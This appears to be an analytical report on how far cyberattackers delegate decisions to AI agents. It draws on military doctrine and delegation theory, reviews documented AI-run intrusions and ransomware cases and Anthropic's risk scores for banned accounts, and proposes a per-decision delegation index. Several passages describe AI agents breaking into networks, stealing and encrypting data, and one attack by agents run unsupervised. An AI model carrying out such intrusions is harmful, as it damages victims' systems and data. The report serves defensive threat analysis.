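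One of the main reasons for delegating in the model does not apply to AI agents. Human subordinates put more effort into finding good projects if the boss can't overrule them, because they expect to get their way. An AI agent has no obvious reason to search harder under the same conditions. An operator therefore gains little by giving up the right to overrule the agent, and has reason to keep that right but use it less often.

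Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that formal authority never leaves the top of an organisation, since the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. By that standard, an AI agent has no formal authority in any attack, because the operator can always shut the agent down. The claim that humans held all the authority would then be true of every attack, so it could not distinguish between them. A measure based on authority therefore has to assess whether the operator had the information and the time to decide otherwise.

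### What the doctrine predicts about attackers

Military practice suggests that commanders delegate decisions that are reversible, urgent and dependent on local information. They keep decisions about the operation's purpose, major targets and irreversible effects. Attackers who delegate for the same reasons should divide their decisions roughly as follows.

| Decision | Can the operator undo it? | Is there time to ask? | Who is likely to know more? | Prediction |
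|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next step inside a network | Usually | Often not | The agent | Delegated early |
| Whether to go quiet when defenders react | Usually | No | The agent | Delegated early |
| Which data to copy | Partly | Usually | The agent knows the contents, the operator knows their worth | Shared |
| Which organisation to attack | Only before the attack begins | Yes | Depends on the operator | Kept |
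| How much to demand | It is easier to lower than to raise | Yes | Depends on the operator | Kept |
| Whether to publish or destroy data | No | Yes | The operator knows the purpose | Kept longest |

Aghion and Tirole's account of what they call contingent delegation helps explain why reversibility matters. In this arrangement, a subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss can step in afterwards with some effort. If that effort is worth 40 to her, she will step in to gain 100 but not to gain 10, so she leaves small matters alone and keeps some control over large ones. But this only works if stepping in afterwards can still change the result. A review after an agent has published stolen records can't undo the publication, so the operator must either approve the act in advance or delegate it completely.

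The criteria conflict when a decision is both urgent and irreversible, such as whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. Commanders deal with this by making part of the decision early, as a rule, and leaving the crew to judge whether the rule applies. The right to act in self-defence goes further. Joint Staff J7 trainers stress that US commanders always have it, however lethal the result. Attackers should face such conflicts less often because they usually choose when to strike. When they do face one, the doctrine implies that the operator will have written a rule beforehand, which an investigator could look for in the scaffolding.

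Economic theory adds a qualification that the manuals lack. Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to keep decisions they already know a lot about, including what managers call their core competencies. A skilled intruder might therefore keep technical choices that a novice would hand over, but let an agent negotiate a ransom in a language the intruder doesn't speak. If attackers' skills explain this division better than reversibility and urgency do, the manuals' prediction is wrong, or at least incomplete.

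How companies divide decisions supports the prediction about ransoms. Aghion and Tirole observe that headquarters have traditionally kept control of decisions that affect the whole firm's image or strategy, such as advertising and union bargaining, and left manufacturing and purchasing to the divisions. A ransom demand resembles union bargaining because what a gang accepts from one victim influences what the next will offer.

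Manuals are also imperfect evidence of what commanders do. General Stephen Townsend, then in charge of Army training and doctrine, acknowledged in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". According to the Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making*, live drone images and uninterrupted communications have made it so easy for senior officers to get involved that they now make decisions that should be made several levels below them. Operators may meddle for the same reason. The attacker in the Mexican case, who sent a prompt after about every five commands, could watch the work and redirect it with almost no effort, which an attacker with hundreds of victims couldn't do.

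The prediction would be wrong if operators routinely approved individual commands but let agents choose the victims, or if attackers delegated destructive acts to agents as readily as the next step inside a network. The few documented cases allow a rough test.

### Why covert groups delegate differently

Criminals and terrorists, unlike armies, can't supervise their members in the open. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro explains in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) that leaders of terrorist groups need to control how their operatives use violence and money, because operatives often disagree with them about both. But control requires messages, reports and accounts, which can lead the police to the group. Leaders under heavy pressure from the state may therefore delegate decisions they would prefer to keep.

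Al-Qaeda's leaders had this problem in Iraq. In 2005 the group's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its Iraqi branch, urging him to reconsider his attacks on Shia civilians, but Zarqawi continued them. The leaders had formal authority over him but very little real authority, as they were in hiding and far away.

Ransomware gangs are a closer comparison, and they count against the simple version of the prediction. Many of them supply software to partners, who pick the victims and carry out the break-ins in return for most of the ransom. The gang sets general rules about which targets are off limits and delegates the choice of victim within those rules, as an air commander does under a weapons control status.

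DarkSide, one such gang, changed its arrangement in May 2021, after an attack with its software led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline in the eastern United States. The gang announced that it would now check each company its partners wanted to attack, "to avoid social consequences in the future". It had moved from a standing rule to approval before action for the choice of target, which had just brought it the attention of the US government. The episode suggests that criminals do take back control of decisions with serious consequences, but perhaps only after those consequences occur.

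AI agents weaken the dilemma that Shapiro describes. An agent has no use for a share of the ransom and no rival political programme, so the operator has less reason to fear disloyalty. The need for secrecy also gives the operator less reason to limit orders, because an agent produces a detailed record of its work however many it receives, as the logs from the Mexican case showed. Human involvement can still leave clues, such as the office hours that Klein noticed in the GTG-1002 campaign. On balance, an operator should find it easier than a terrorist leader to keep the decisions that matter, and is limited more by attention than by secrecy or the risk of disloyalty.

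### Where an agent differs from a subordinate

The Army did not write its doctrine for machines. According to the doctrine, command "depends on actions only human beings can perform", and much of the manual concerns relationships between people. The comparison therefore holds better for some parts of the doctrine than for others.

Trust changes the most when the subordinate is an AI agent. In an army, commanders and subordinates come to trust each other slowly, through shared training and danger. Subordinates take more initiative if they believe their commander will support them when an honest decision turns out badly. An AI agent doesn't need that reassurance, and it may retain nothing between sessions unless the scaffolding stores it. The operator's trust in the agent is closer to confidence in a tool, which comes from testing it.

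Testing can be quicker than building trust because an operator who finds a set of instructions that works can run a hundred copies of the agent in parallel, while a commander who trusts a captain has only one such captain. But the copies also share their faults. Suppose each of a hundred human subordinates has an independent 1 per cent chance of making a disastrous choice. On average one of them will make it, and there is practically no chance that they all will. If a hundred copies of an agent have the same fault and meet the same situation, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all make the disastrous choice together. The average is still one disastrous choice, but the copies are far more likely to ruin the whole operation at once. A careful operator would therefore keep some decisions that a commander might safely leave to individual officers.

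Agents can also supervise one another, as in the system of linked agents that Google described, so an approval step may involve no human. A record of an approval is evidence that a decision was reserved for a human only if a human gave the approval.

When an operator delegates authority to an AI agent, only the operator can be held accountable. According to the U.S. Army, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do, and subordinates answer to them for how they use that authority. An agent can't answer to anyone in this sense because it has no career or freedom to lose. The operator can stop it, rewrite its instructions or replace the model, which may prevent further mistakes but can't deter the agent from making one.

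Conflicting aims also shape an agent's behavior more than they usually shape a subordinate's. A developer has trained the model before any attacker uses it, and in the Mexican case Claude refused some of the attacker's requests and questioned others. Officers may refuse unlawful orders too, but their commander normally wants them to, whereas an attacker wants the agent to comply. An attacker may therefore keep a decision only because the agent won't make it. In the logs, that would look like a reserved decision, even though the attacker would gladly have delegated it.

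Commander's intent, mission orders, reserved decisions and the three forms of delegation apply well to AI agents. They concern instructions and permissions, which an operator often has to write down more explicitly for an agent than a commander would for an experienced officer. Disciplined initiative also applies as a description of behaviour, since an investigator can check whether an agent departed from its instructions and whether the departure served the stated purpose. It is riskier with an agent, because the operator can't rely on the agent to share unstated assumptions about what is off limits.

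The prediction mostly still holds because reversibility, urgency and local information depend on the decision, not on who makes it. However, attackers may stop delegating at a different point than generals do. A general who delegates badly can lose soldiers, while an attacker whose agent fails at a break-in has usually lost only one victim out of many. The attacker therefore has less reason to keep any decision whose worst likely result is a failed attack.

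## The view that attackers automate tasks and delegate little judgement

Comparing an AI agent with a subordinate officer only makes sense if the agent can exercise judgement when an operator leaves a decision to it. Sceptics doubt that it can, or at least that attackers let it. They think attackers have automated a lot of tedious work but still do the thinking themselves, and that observers have mistaken long unattended runs for independent decisions.

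### Unattended programs that decided nothing

Malicious software has run without supervision for decades. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. It generated internet addresses at random and sent itself to each one, so nobody chose which computers it infected. WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. It demanded $300 from each victim at first, an amount its creators had set in advance.

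If analysts counted actions, both attacks would score close to 100 per cent, because software carried out practically every step, yet neither program exercised any judgement. The worms also show that when no human picks a victim, the software hasn't necessarily weighed one victim against another. People can leave the choice to chance or to a rule such as "any machine that answers". To show that an agent made a judgement, an investigator needs evidence that it responded to what it found in a way nobody had written down beforehand.

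### Automation, autonomy and the six levels

Roboticists have long distinguished automation from autonomy. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks without human intervention, as a factory robot does when it makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system has to adapt its actions to reach a goal in situations its designers never programmed, so a system isn't autonomous just because it runs for hours on a single goal.

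He distinguishes AI agents from older tools, though. A traditional scanner crawls a website and flags whatever matches its list of known flaws, while an agent can decide which parts of the site look promising and interpret what it finds there. He adapts the industry's scale for self-driving cars to place systems between these two extremes. His version uses the term LLM, short for large language model, the kind of model inside an AI agent.

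| Level | Name | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing | Everything, which is practically impossible |
| 1 | Manual tools | Carries out commands | Make every decision |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Suggests a plan and writes code | Supervise and carry out every action |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Plans, scans and breaks in, in well-defined scenarios | Handle unusual cases, check results and decide on fixes |
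| 4 | Cybersecurity AI | Does all of this and proposes fixes | Oversee the work and guide it in complex cases |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does all of this in any conditions | Nothing |

In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches put the most advanced systems at Level 3 or 4 and none at Level 5. His main example is XBOW, a commercial system that attacks software to find its flaws. XBOW topped the leaderboard at HackerOne, a site where companies reward people for reporting flaws. Its makers advertised that it "requires no human input", but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches builds a rival system, which he places at Level 4, so his ranking of particular products deserves some caution, though the distinction between levels doesn't depend on that ranking.

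The scale suits security testing better than crime. The main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is that Level 4 software also deals with fixing flaws, which attackers have no reason to do. An agent that picked its own victim, broke in and set the ransom could therefore be rated Level 3, the same as an agent that a person had aimed at a named company.

Mayoral-Vilches also excludes from Level 5 any system whose work a person can veto, even if that person only reviews it later. Operators can nearly always switch their agents off, so hardly any attack would qualify. Like formal authority, this standard can't be used to distinguish between attacks.

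### The dispute over GTG-1002

Sceptics have mainly criticised Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which security companies usually release with such accounts. These are traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have entered their systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one security consultant's verdict, "90% Flex 10% Value", and a specialist writing as djnn, who complained that outsiders could verify very little. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same criticism, and Daniel Card, who also works in security, called the affair "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

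Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". Meta released open models, so LeCun also had an interest in the matter. His accusation about Anthropic's motives has no bearing on who made the decisions in the campaign.

The missing indicators are a more serious problem, though they matter mainly for establishing whether the intrusions happened as Anthropic described and who was responsible. Publishing them would have made Anthropic's account more credible, but it would not have settled how much judgement the operators had delegated, because a malicious file has the same fingerprint whether a person or a model decided to use it.

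The Stack contrasts Anthropic's account with a report that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier, which included indicators of compromise and described another group with suspected links to China. Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models, partly because of the pace and variety of its campaigns and partly because of "nonsensical decisions". Those decisions count against the sceptics' view, because if a model's poor choices made it into real attacks, the attackers had either let the model choose or accepted its suggestions without much thought.

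Paganini gives the most specific version of the sceptics' claim. He argues that in GTG-1002 people, not the model, chose the victims, judged how far to escalate and dealt with unexpected defences. In Anthropic's own account, a person entered each target, which fits his claim about who chose the victims. His claim about unexpected defences is the easiest to test against later attacks, because responses to them can leave traces in the recorded commands.

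### A test for delegated judgement

The sceptics' view implies a test of whether the agent changed its plan to suit an obstacle or opportunity that nobody had foreseen. A prewritten script that tries a second password when the first one fails would not pass, because its author expected the failure.

Suppose the agent sent after the freight company's customer database finds that the company has moved its records to an outside supplier. A script would fail or stop. An agent might report the problem and wait, or it might adapt by identifying the supplier and breaking into that company instead, which would also mean choosing a new victim.

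What looks like an agent's own initiative can still come from the operator. In the Mexican case, Claude took some follow-up steps on a civil registry server without being prompted to in that session. Check Point Research found that these steps were consistent with material the attacker had stored for the agent earlier, so the attacker may well have planned them.

### The intrusion of 10 May 2026

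On 10 May 2026 an attacker broke into a server through a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running code, and collected login details there. The attacker used them to reach a second server and copied the contents of an internal database. Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded the commands. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) attributes only the part after the break-in to an AI agent. He assumes the attack was automated and asks whether someone wrote the commands beforehand or a model composed them during the attack.

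His attribution rests on four features of the commands:

- The intruder copied particular tables from a database that nothing on the server identified. One of them did not belong to the type of application that the other tables suggested.
- A comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands like a planning note.
- The commands arranged and shortened their output in ways that suit a program more than a human reader.
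- Later commands reused information that earlier ones had just returned, such as a password.

Clark concedes that the last two could also come from a well-written script, although he thinks the whole combination points to an agent. A human could have left the comment. Clark rules that out because the commands arrived at "sub-second cadence", but those he gives times for are 8 to 22 seconds apart. That is quick for someone typing by hand, but not for someone pasting in prepared commands.

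The choice of tables is the best evidence of judgement. Clark thinks the agent guessed their names from its general knowledge of similar applications. However, the intruder had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before copying the first one, so the agent may have read the list and picked the most promising. That would be a better example of responding to the unexpected than a guess. The published commands also don't rule out a script with a stock list of valuable table names.

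The case therefore passes the test only weakly. The intruder coped with an unfamiliar database, but Clark doesn't show an approach failing and a different one replacing it. The clearest evidence of an agent at work also covers only 113 seconds. Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, but his timeline runs for nearly 69 minutes. He gives the pause before the attacker first used the stolen login details as 48 minutes in one place and four minutes in another. Either pause would have given a person time to review the first stage's output and decide to continue.

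Clark made a limited claim, which Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, reported as an attack "driven entirely by AI". Clark's own summary, that attackers "replace their scripts with AI", is closer to the sceptics' position. He describes the change as one of cost. An attacker who relies on scripts has to pay a programmer to adapt them to each new kind of target, while an attacker with an agent pays for computing. But adapting a script to a new target takes judgement, so an attacker who replaces the programmer with an agent delegates that judgement too.

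### The ten-hour ransomware attack

On 2 September 2026, Unit 42, the threat intelligence and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a larger attack in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. A human attacker used several specialised agents to break into a company's network in a ransomware attack. The agents mapped internal systems, searched code for passwords and took over powerful accounts. They used more than 50 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue in under ten hours, work that would have taken human teams about two weeks.

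That makes the attack about 34 times as fast as the human teams if "two weeks" means 336 hours of continuous work, and eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour working days. Either figure fits the claim that agents only speed up human attackers. So does Unit 42's account that the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. The attacker also had the idea of leaving the victim an 80-page report on its security failings, and told the agent to write it.

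Unit 42 also says that the agents "monitored, evaluated, acted and re-planned in real time". That would meet the sceptics' test if it describes responses to surprises, but Unit 42 gives no example of a changed plan. The most likely occasion for one was when a security control stopped an attempt to plant hidden access in the company's systems. Unit 42 doesn't say whether the agents then tried something else, gave up or waited for instructions.

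The attacker told Unit 42 during ransom negotiations that they had used AI, but someone demanding a ransom has reason to seem formidable. Unit 42 also found independent signs of AI use, including files that agents used to pass notes to each other and simultaneous requests to several models. These signs are good evidence that agents did the work, but weaker evidence of how well the agents adapted.

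### What changed after February 2026

The second International AI Safety Report, published by Bengio, Clare and colleagues in February 2026, supported the sceptics. It stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end, and explained that agents couldn't reliably complete long sequences of steps. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors without help. People still supplied the strategy, broke the work into manageable pieces and stepped in when something went wrong.

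Five months later, Sysdig published *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), which describes what Clark considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran end to end. The agent recovered from its errors unaided. When it created an administrator account and then couldn't log in, it produced a correction for the likely cause 31 seconds later, and the next login worked. It abandoned another approach after learning that the target did not use the default setting it had relied on. Clark points out that each correction fitted the particular failure, which a simple instruction to retry would not achieve. This case meets the sceptics' test much more clearly than the May intrusion does.

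The human part of the operation is harder to see, because Clark could not see the agent's instructions and doesn't know where it got the login details for its main target. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objects that a person, apparently an unskilled one, still directed the model. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* also stresses that the operation needed a human in the loop. Somebody certainly set the agent running, but without its instructions, neither Walton nor Clark can show who chose the victim.

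Walton's evidence of incompetence may even be evidence of delegation. The agent encrypted the victim's data without keeping the key, so paying the ransom couldn't have recovered the data. The ransom note contained a Bitcoin address that also appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation. Clark can't tell whether the operator supplied it or the model made it up. If the model made it up, the operator had left even the payment arrangements to the agent, probably through carelessness.

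In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Richard Emerson describes one agentic ransomware case as running end to end without being fully autonomous. Both can be true because an agent can work through every stage of an attack while a person makes some of the decisions. The same applies to the linked agents that Google reported in November. After these cases, the February statement no longer holds for the technical stages of an attack. But neither Google's case nor JADEPUFFER shows an agent choosing an attack's purpose without a person.

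### What the sceptics keep and what they lose

The sceptics are right that hours of unattended work and high action shares are weak evidence of how much judgement attackers delegate. They also still have a good case that attackers keep the largest decisions for themselves. The attacker made those decisions in the Unit 42 case, and no published evidence shows who made them in the two Sysdig cases. Even an attack without a human attacker need not involve an agent with aims of its own. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport blames the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's choice to run them unsupervised.

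Proponents of this view can no longer argue, as Paganini did in 2025, that agents cannot respond to the unexpected. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 points out that attackers still use familiar techniques, and rightly explains that these depend on the technology under attack. But this does not support the view either, because an agent may use the same technique whether it chose the target itself or a person chose it.

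Even if agents merely speed up human attackers, that speed can also depend on delegated judgement. A script is fast but stops when it meets a problem its author didn't foresee, and the attack then has to wait for a person to solve it. JADEPUFFER's agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, and someone who spent two minutes checking each would have needed 20 hours. An attack can keep up that pace through unexpected failures only if the operator lets the agent decide how to respond to them.

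## The view that added harm matters more than autonomy

A victim loses the same data whether a person or an agent decided to take it. Some analysts therefore want defenders to ask how much more damage attackers do with AI than they would have done without it. Autonomy is then just one of several things that affect the answer. DeBolt (2026), in *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*, tells security leaders to look for the points where AI changes the cost, speed or scale of an intrusion. (DeBolt is president of Intel 471, a threat intelligence company that sponsored the article.)

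Measuring added harm avoids much of the argument about judgement. In August 2026, THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* summarised research from around the Black Hat security conference, which showed AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks while the methods stayed the same. Someone who measures harm would count the additional attacks even though the methods are familiar, whereas a sceptic could take the unchanged methods as proof that little has changed.

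### Uplift

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), calls the added harm "uplift" and defines it as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". Anthropic's investigators look for uplift in speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly attackers move from one stage to the next, and scale is how many victims they can handle. Depth is vaguer, because Anthropic uses the word for both how far attackers get into a victim's systems and how much they know.

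In a hypothetical case, an AI agent lets a gang that robs freight companies attack more of them and take more from each, but a slightly smaller share of the attacks succeed.

| How the gang works | Attacks per month | Success rate | Average damage | Damage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 1 in 4 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| With an agent, and a human approves each break-in | 12 | 1 in 5 | $300,000 | $720,000 |
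| With an agent, and nobody approves break-ins | 20 | 1 in 5 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |

The uplift without approvals is $1 million a month. The gang would get $520,000 of that even if it still made the decision to break in itself, so delegating that decision accounts for slightly less than half of the uplift.

An attacker can also get much more or much less uplift from AI than the amount of delegation suggests. A novice who gets working malware from a chatbot and runs the attack personally has delegated no operational decisions, but may do damage they couldn't have done before. An expert may let an agent run an entire intrusion that the expert could have finished almost as quickly with ordinary tools.

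The measure's weakness is its first row, which is hypothetical in a real case, just like the hours an attack would have taken by hand. Anthropic relies here on its investigators' judgement rather than on measurement. They conclude, probably correctly, that a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy, for instance, each sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

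### The study of 832 accounts

Anthropic has also tried to score the risk from AI-enabled attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) did so in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* for 832 banned accounts, covering the year to March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The team summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

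This produced 13,873 observations, or nearly 17 per account. The median account used 16 different techniques, so each observation is probably one technique used by one account, regardless of how often the account used it. If so, an account that stole passwords once counts the same as one that did it a thousand times.

The team then gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score, by adding up three parts.

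| Part | Maximum | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, signals from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | A model that can help with the requested harm, an interface that can automate actions |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the model's potential for misuse, not to weaknesses in the victim's systems.

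Risk formulas traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to catch cases that are worrying but incomplete, such as someone who has built working malware but not yet used it. As a result, the same score can describe very different situations. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 60, and so does an account with 20 for each, but only the second has any recorded impact. The score therefore ranks cases by how much attention they deserve, as its designers intended, and does not measure uplift in the sense of the September report. It also gives more points to skilled attackers, although an expert probably gains less from AI than a novice does.

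The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

Most attackers used AI to prepare. About two-thirds developed malware with it, while only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. In the second half of the year, attackers used AI later in their intrusions. Its use to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft rose by 6.2 per cent, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

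The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. The number also varied little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives averages of about 16 techniques for the least skilled attackers and 20 for the most skilled.

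These results suggest that it is more useful to look at what attackers use AI for than at how much they use it. Delegation is still relevant, because lateral movement depends on choices made inside an unfamiliar network. But the study doesn't separate attackers who let an agent choose the route from those who only asked for a script.

### Why GTG-1002 scored 100

GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work, fits the harm view least well. It received the maximum score of 100, although its operators used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more.

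Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart. The operators' scaffolding allowed the agent to link the stages of an attack and choose its next step without waiting for them. The agent also changed its approach when it found unexpected systems, although a human directed the final removal of data. To explain the most dangerous case in their study, the investigators had to describe how the operators had divided decisions between themselves and the agent, because a harm score could show that the case was serious but not why.

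The scores don't prove that orchestration was the reason GTG-1002 scored so high. A case needs full marks in all three parts to reach 100, and no part awards points specifically for orchestration. The closest criterion gives credit for interfaces that can automate actions, but 80 per cent of the accounts used Claude Code, so most of them would have earned that credit too. GTG-1002 also received full marks for threat and impact because it broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. A group with the same skill and victims might have scored nearly as high with an agent that asked permission at every step. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to compare accounts with similar operators and targets but different degrees of orchestration.

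Even so, the investigators' explanation is plausible. Orchestration lets a few people pursue many victims at once, which is a large part of what "scale" means. It is also an earlier warning sign than past damage, because an operator who builds a system that needs no approvals becomes more dangerous before the system has harmed anyone.

### How far to trust the results

All the data come from Anthropic, which can't see attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. The popularity of Claude Code among the 832 accounts is also little evidence of what other attackers use. Google Cloud's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives independent support for the general trend. In it, Google's threat analysts and its security subsidiary Mandiant describe intrusions that attackers run at machine speed through ready-made agent frameworks. This makes it less likely that the shift towards live operations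 is limited to Claude's users, but it can't confirm the percentages.

The sample is also probably skewed towards busy and careless attackers and away from quiet ones, because it includes only accounts with enough detail to map. A group that used several accounts could appear as several actors. Guru and colleagues say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a sample chosen for its detail can show at most that the mix of cases has changed.

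Claude graded part of the score, assessing each attacker's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, including whether those tools were custom-made. This is risky when Claude may have written the tools, because a novice with an expert's code can look like an expert. When Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade, the ranking hardly changed. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation across all 832 was 0.96. This is reassuring about the ranking, but it doesn't rule out a general upward drift in scores. If every score rose by five points as Claude's code improved, the ranking would stay the same while more accounts reached medium risk.

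A small rise in the average score could greatly increase the share above the line. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about six points would take that share from 33 to 56 per cent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. More capable models could also have raised the vulnerability part of the score even if attackers' requests stayed the same, although that would be a real increase in danger.

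The score gives points for using agentic interfaces, so it partly assumes that autonomy adds to harm and is a poor tool for testing whether it does. Guru and colleagues nevertheless found no statistical difference in risk between people who used only the chat interface, the programming interface or the agentic tools. Either the interface points are too few to matter or the chat users scored more points elsewhere. The finding about lateral movement may also be partly circular, because Guru and colleagues give lateral movement one of the highest risk weights in their scoring.

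The rise from 33 to 56 per cent is thus reasonable evidence that the cases Anthropic catches have become more worrying, but weak evidence of how much more harm AI is causing. It does not measure how much of that harm comes from delegation.

### The gap in the ATT&CK catalogue

All 13,873 observations fit existing entries in ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues found no entry for an agent that runs a whole chain of attack stages, decides where to go next or selects targets by itself. They propose new categories that would apply across the existing ones, to describe how an attacker links techniques and who makes the decisions. Anthropic was discussing possible changes with MITRE when the study came out in June.

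MITRE had already begun to add entries about AI. The security company SCYTHE reports that version 19 of its catalogue, released on 28 April, included "Query Public AI Services" and "Generate Content". That version also split defence evasion, the largest category in Anthropic's study, into two categories, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. Anyone who repeats the study with the current catalogue will have to reclassify the old observations before comparing results.

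Version 20 of ATT&CK followed on 13 October. MITRE announced further "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in the October edition of its *Updates* (2026) and added the AI-assisted breach of the Mexican government as a documented campaign. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks nine additions, including direct and indirect prompt injection. A Japanese summary by 三村, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (2026), also lists data theft through AI agents.

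These additions don't appear to fill the gap. Prompt injection means slipping instructions to an AI system to make it misbehave, so the AI is the target. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Data theft through an agent is a single step in an attack. None of the additions that MITRE, Rees and 三村 describe covers an agent that links the steps together or chooses the victim.

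MITRE may have a principled reason to leave orchestration out of ATT&CK. According to the security site Hermes Codex, MITRE holds that AI changes the scale and tools of an attack but not the attacker's goals. ATT&CK helps defenders recognise behaviour in their own systems, and the AI provider is often better placed than the victim to see orchestration. But investigators at providers use ATT&CK too, and without a shared entry they will each describe orchestration in their own terms, as Anthropic and Google already do.

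A single entry for orchestration might not stay useful for long. In June, Anthropic called scaffolding the more durable way to tell high-risk attackers from the rest. By September, it reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by frameworks that anyone can download. If most serious attackers soon use an agent to link the stages of an attack, the entry will no longer distinguish between them. An entry for autonomous target selection would be more informative because it would record who made a particular decision.

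## A measure that scores each decision separately

If investigators recorded who made each decision in an attack, and not just who chose the target, they could use the measure described here to combine the answers into a single number. It draws on decades of research on automation, but the list of decisions, the weights and the formula are new, and nobody has tested them on a large set of cases. The measure produces a delegation profile, a table showing how far the operator left each kind of decision to the agent. The delegation index is the weighted average of the profile and runs from 0 (the human decides everything) to 100 per cent.

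### What the measure borrows

The scoring scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. Nobody could yet build a vehicle that worked underwater without human help, so Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways to share a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10, it decides and acts, ignoring the person.

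Later researchers applied these levels to entire machines and missions. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the original table's title restricts it to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Scoring each decision separately is closer to the scale's original purpose.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) had already allowed a system to have a different level of automation for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, an agent might map a network, interpret the map and carry out a break-in, but leave a person to choose whether to attack. Its level would be high for three functions and low for choosing an action.

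The new measure also uses separate levels, but it divides an attack by subject, such as the victim or the data, and scores only decision-making. The other three functions make up most of the work, so including them would make the measure much closer to the action share.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommends that the US Defense Department abandon levels of autonomy altogether. The board, which advises the defence secretary, had reviewed many studies of such levels and found the levels counterproductive. They imply that a machine works at one level for a whole mission, although a person may control some of its functions while the computer handles others. The board wanted designers to allocate each function explicitly to a person or the computer, and to let the allocation vary with the mission phase and the rank of the person involved.

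Many recent writers on AI agents still rate autonomy with a single level. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels, from systems that only make recommendations (Level 0) to those that work from end to end with little or no human involvement (Level 3). Like Mayoral-Vilches's scale, this one doesn't record who chose the victim. GTG-1002 and an agent that picked its own victims but needed permission to publish their data would both fit Level 2, which requires approval at critical points. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes four dimensions of authority but combines them into five levels.

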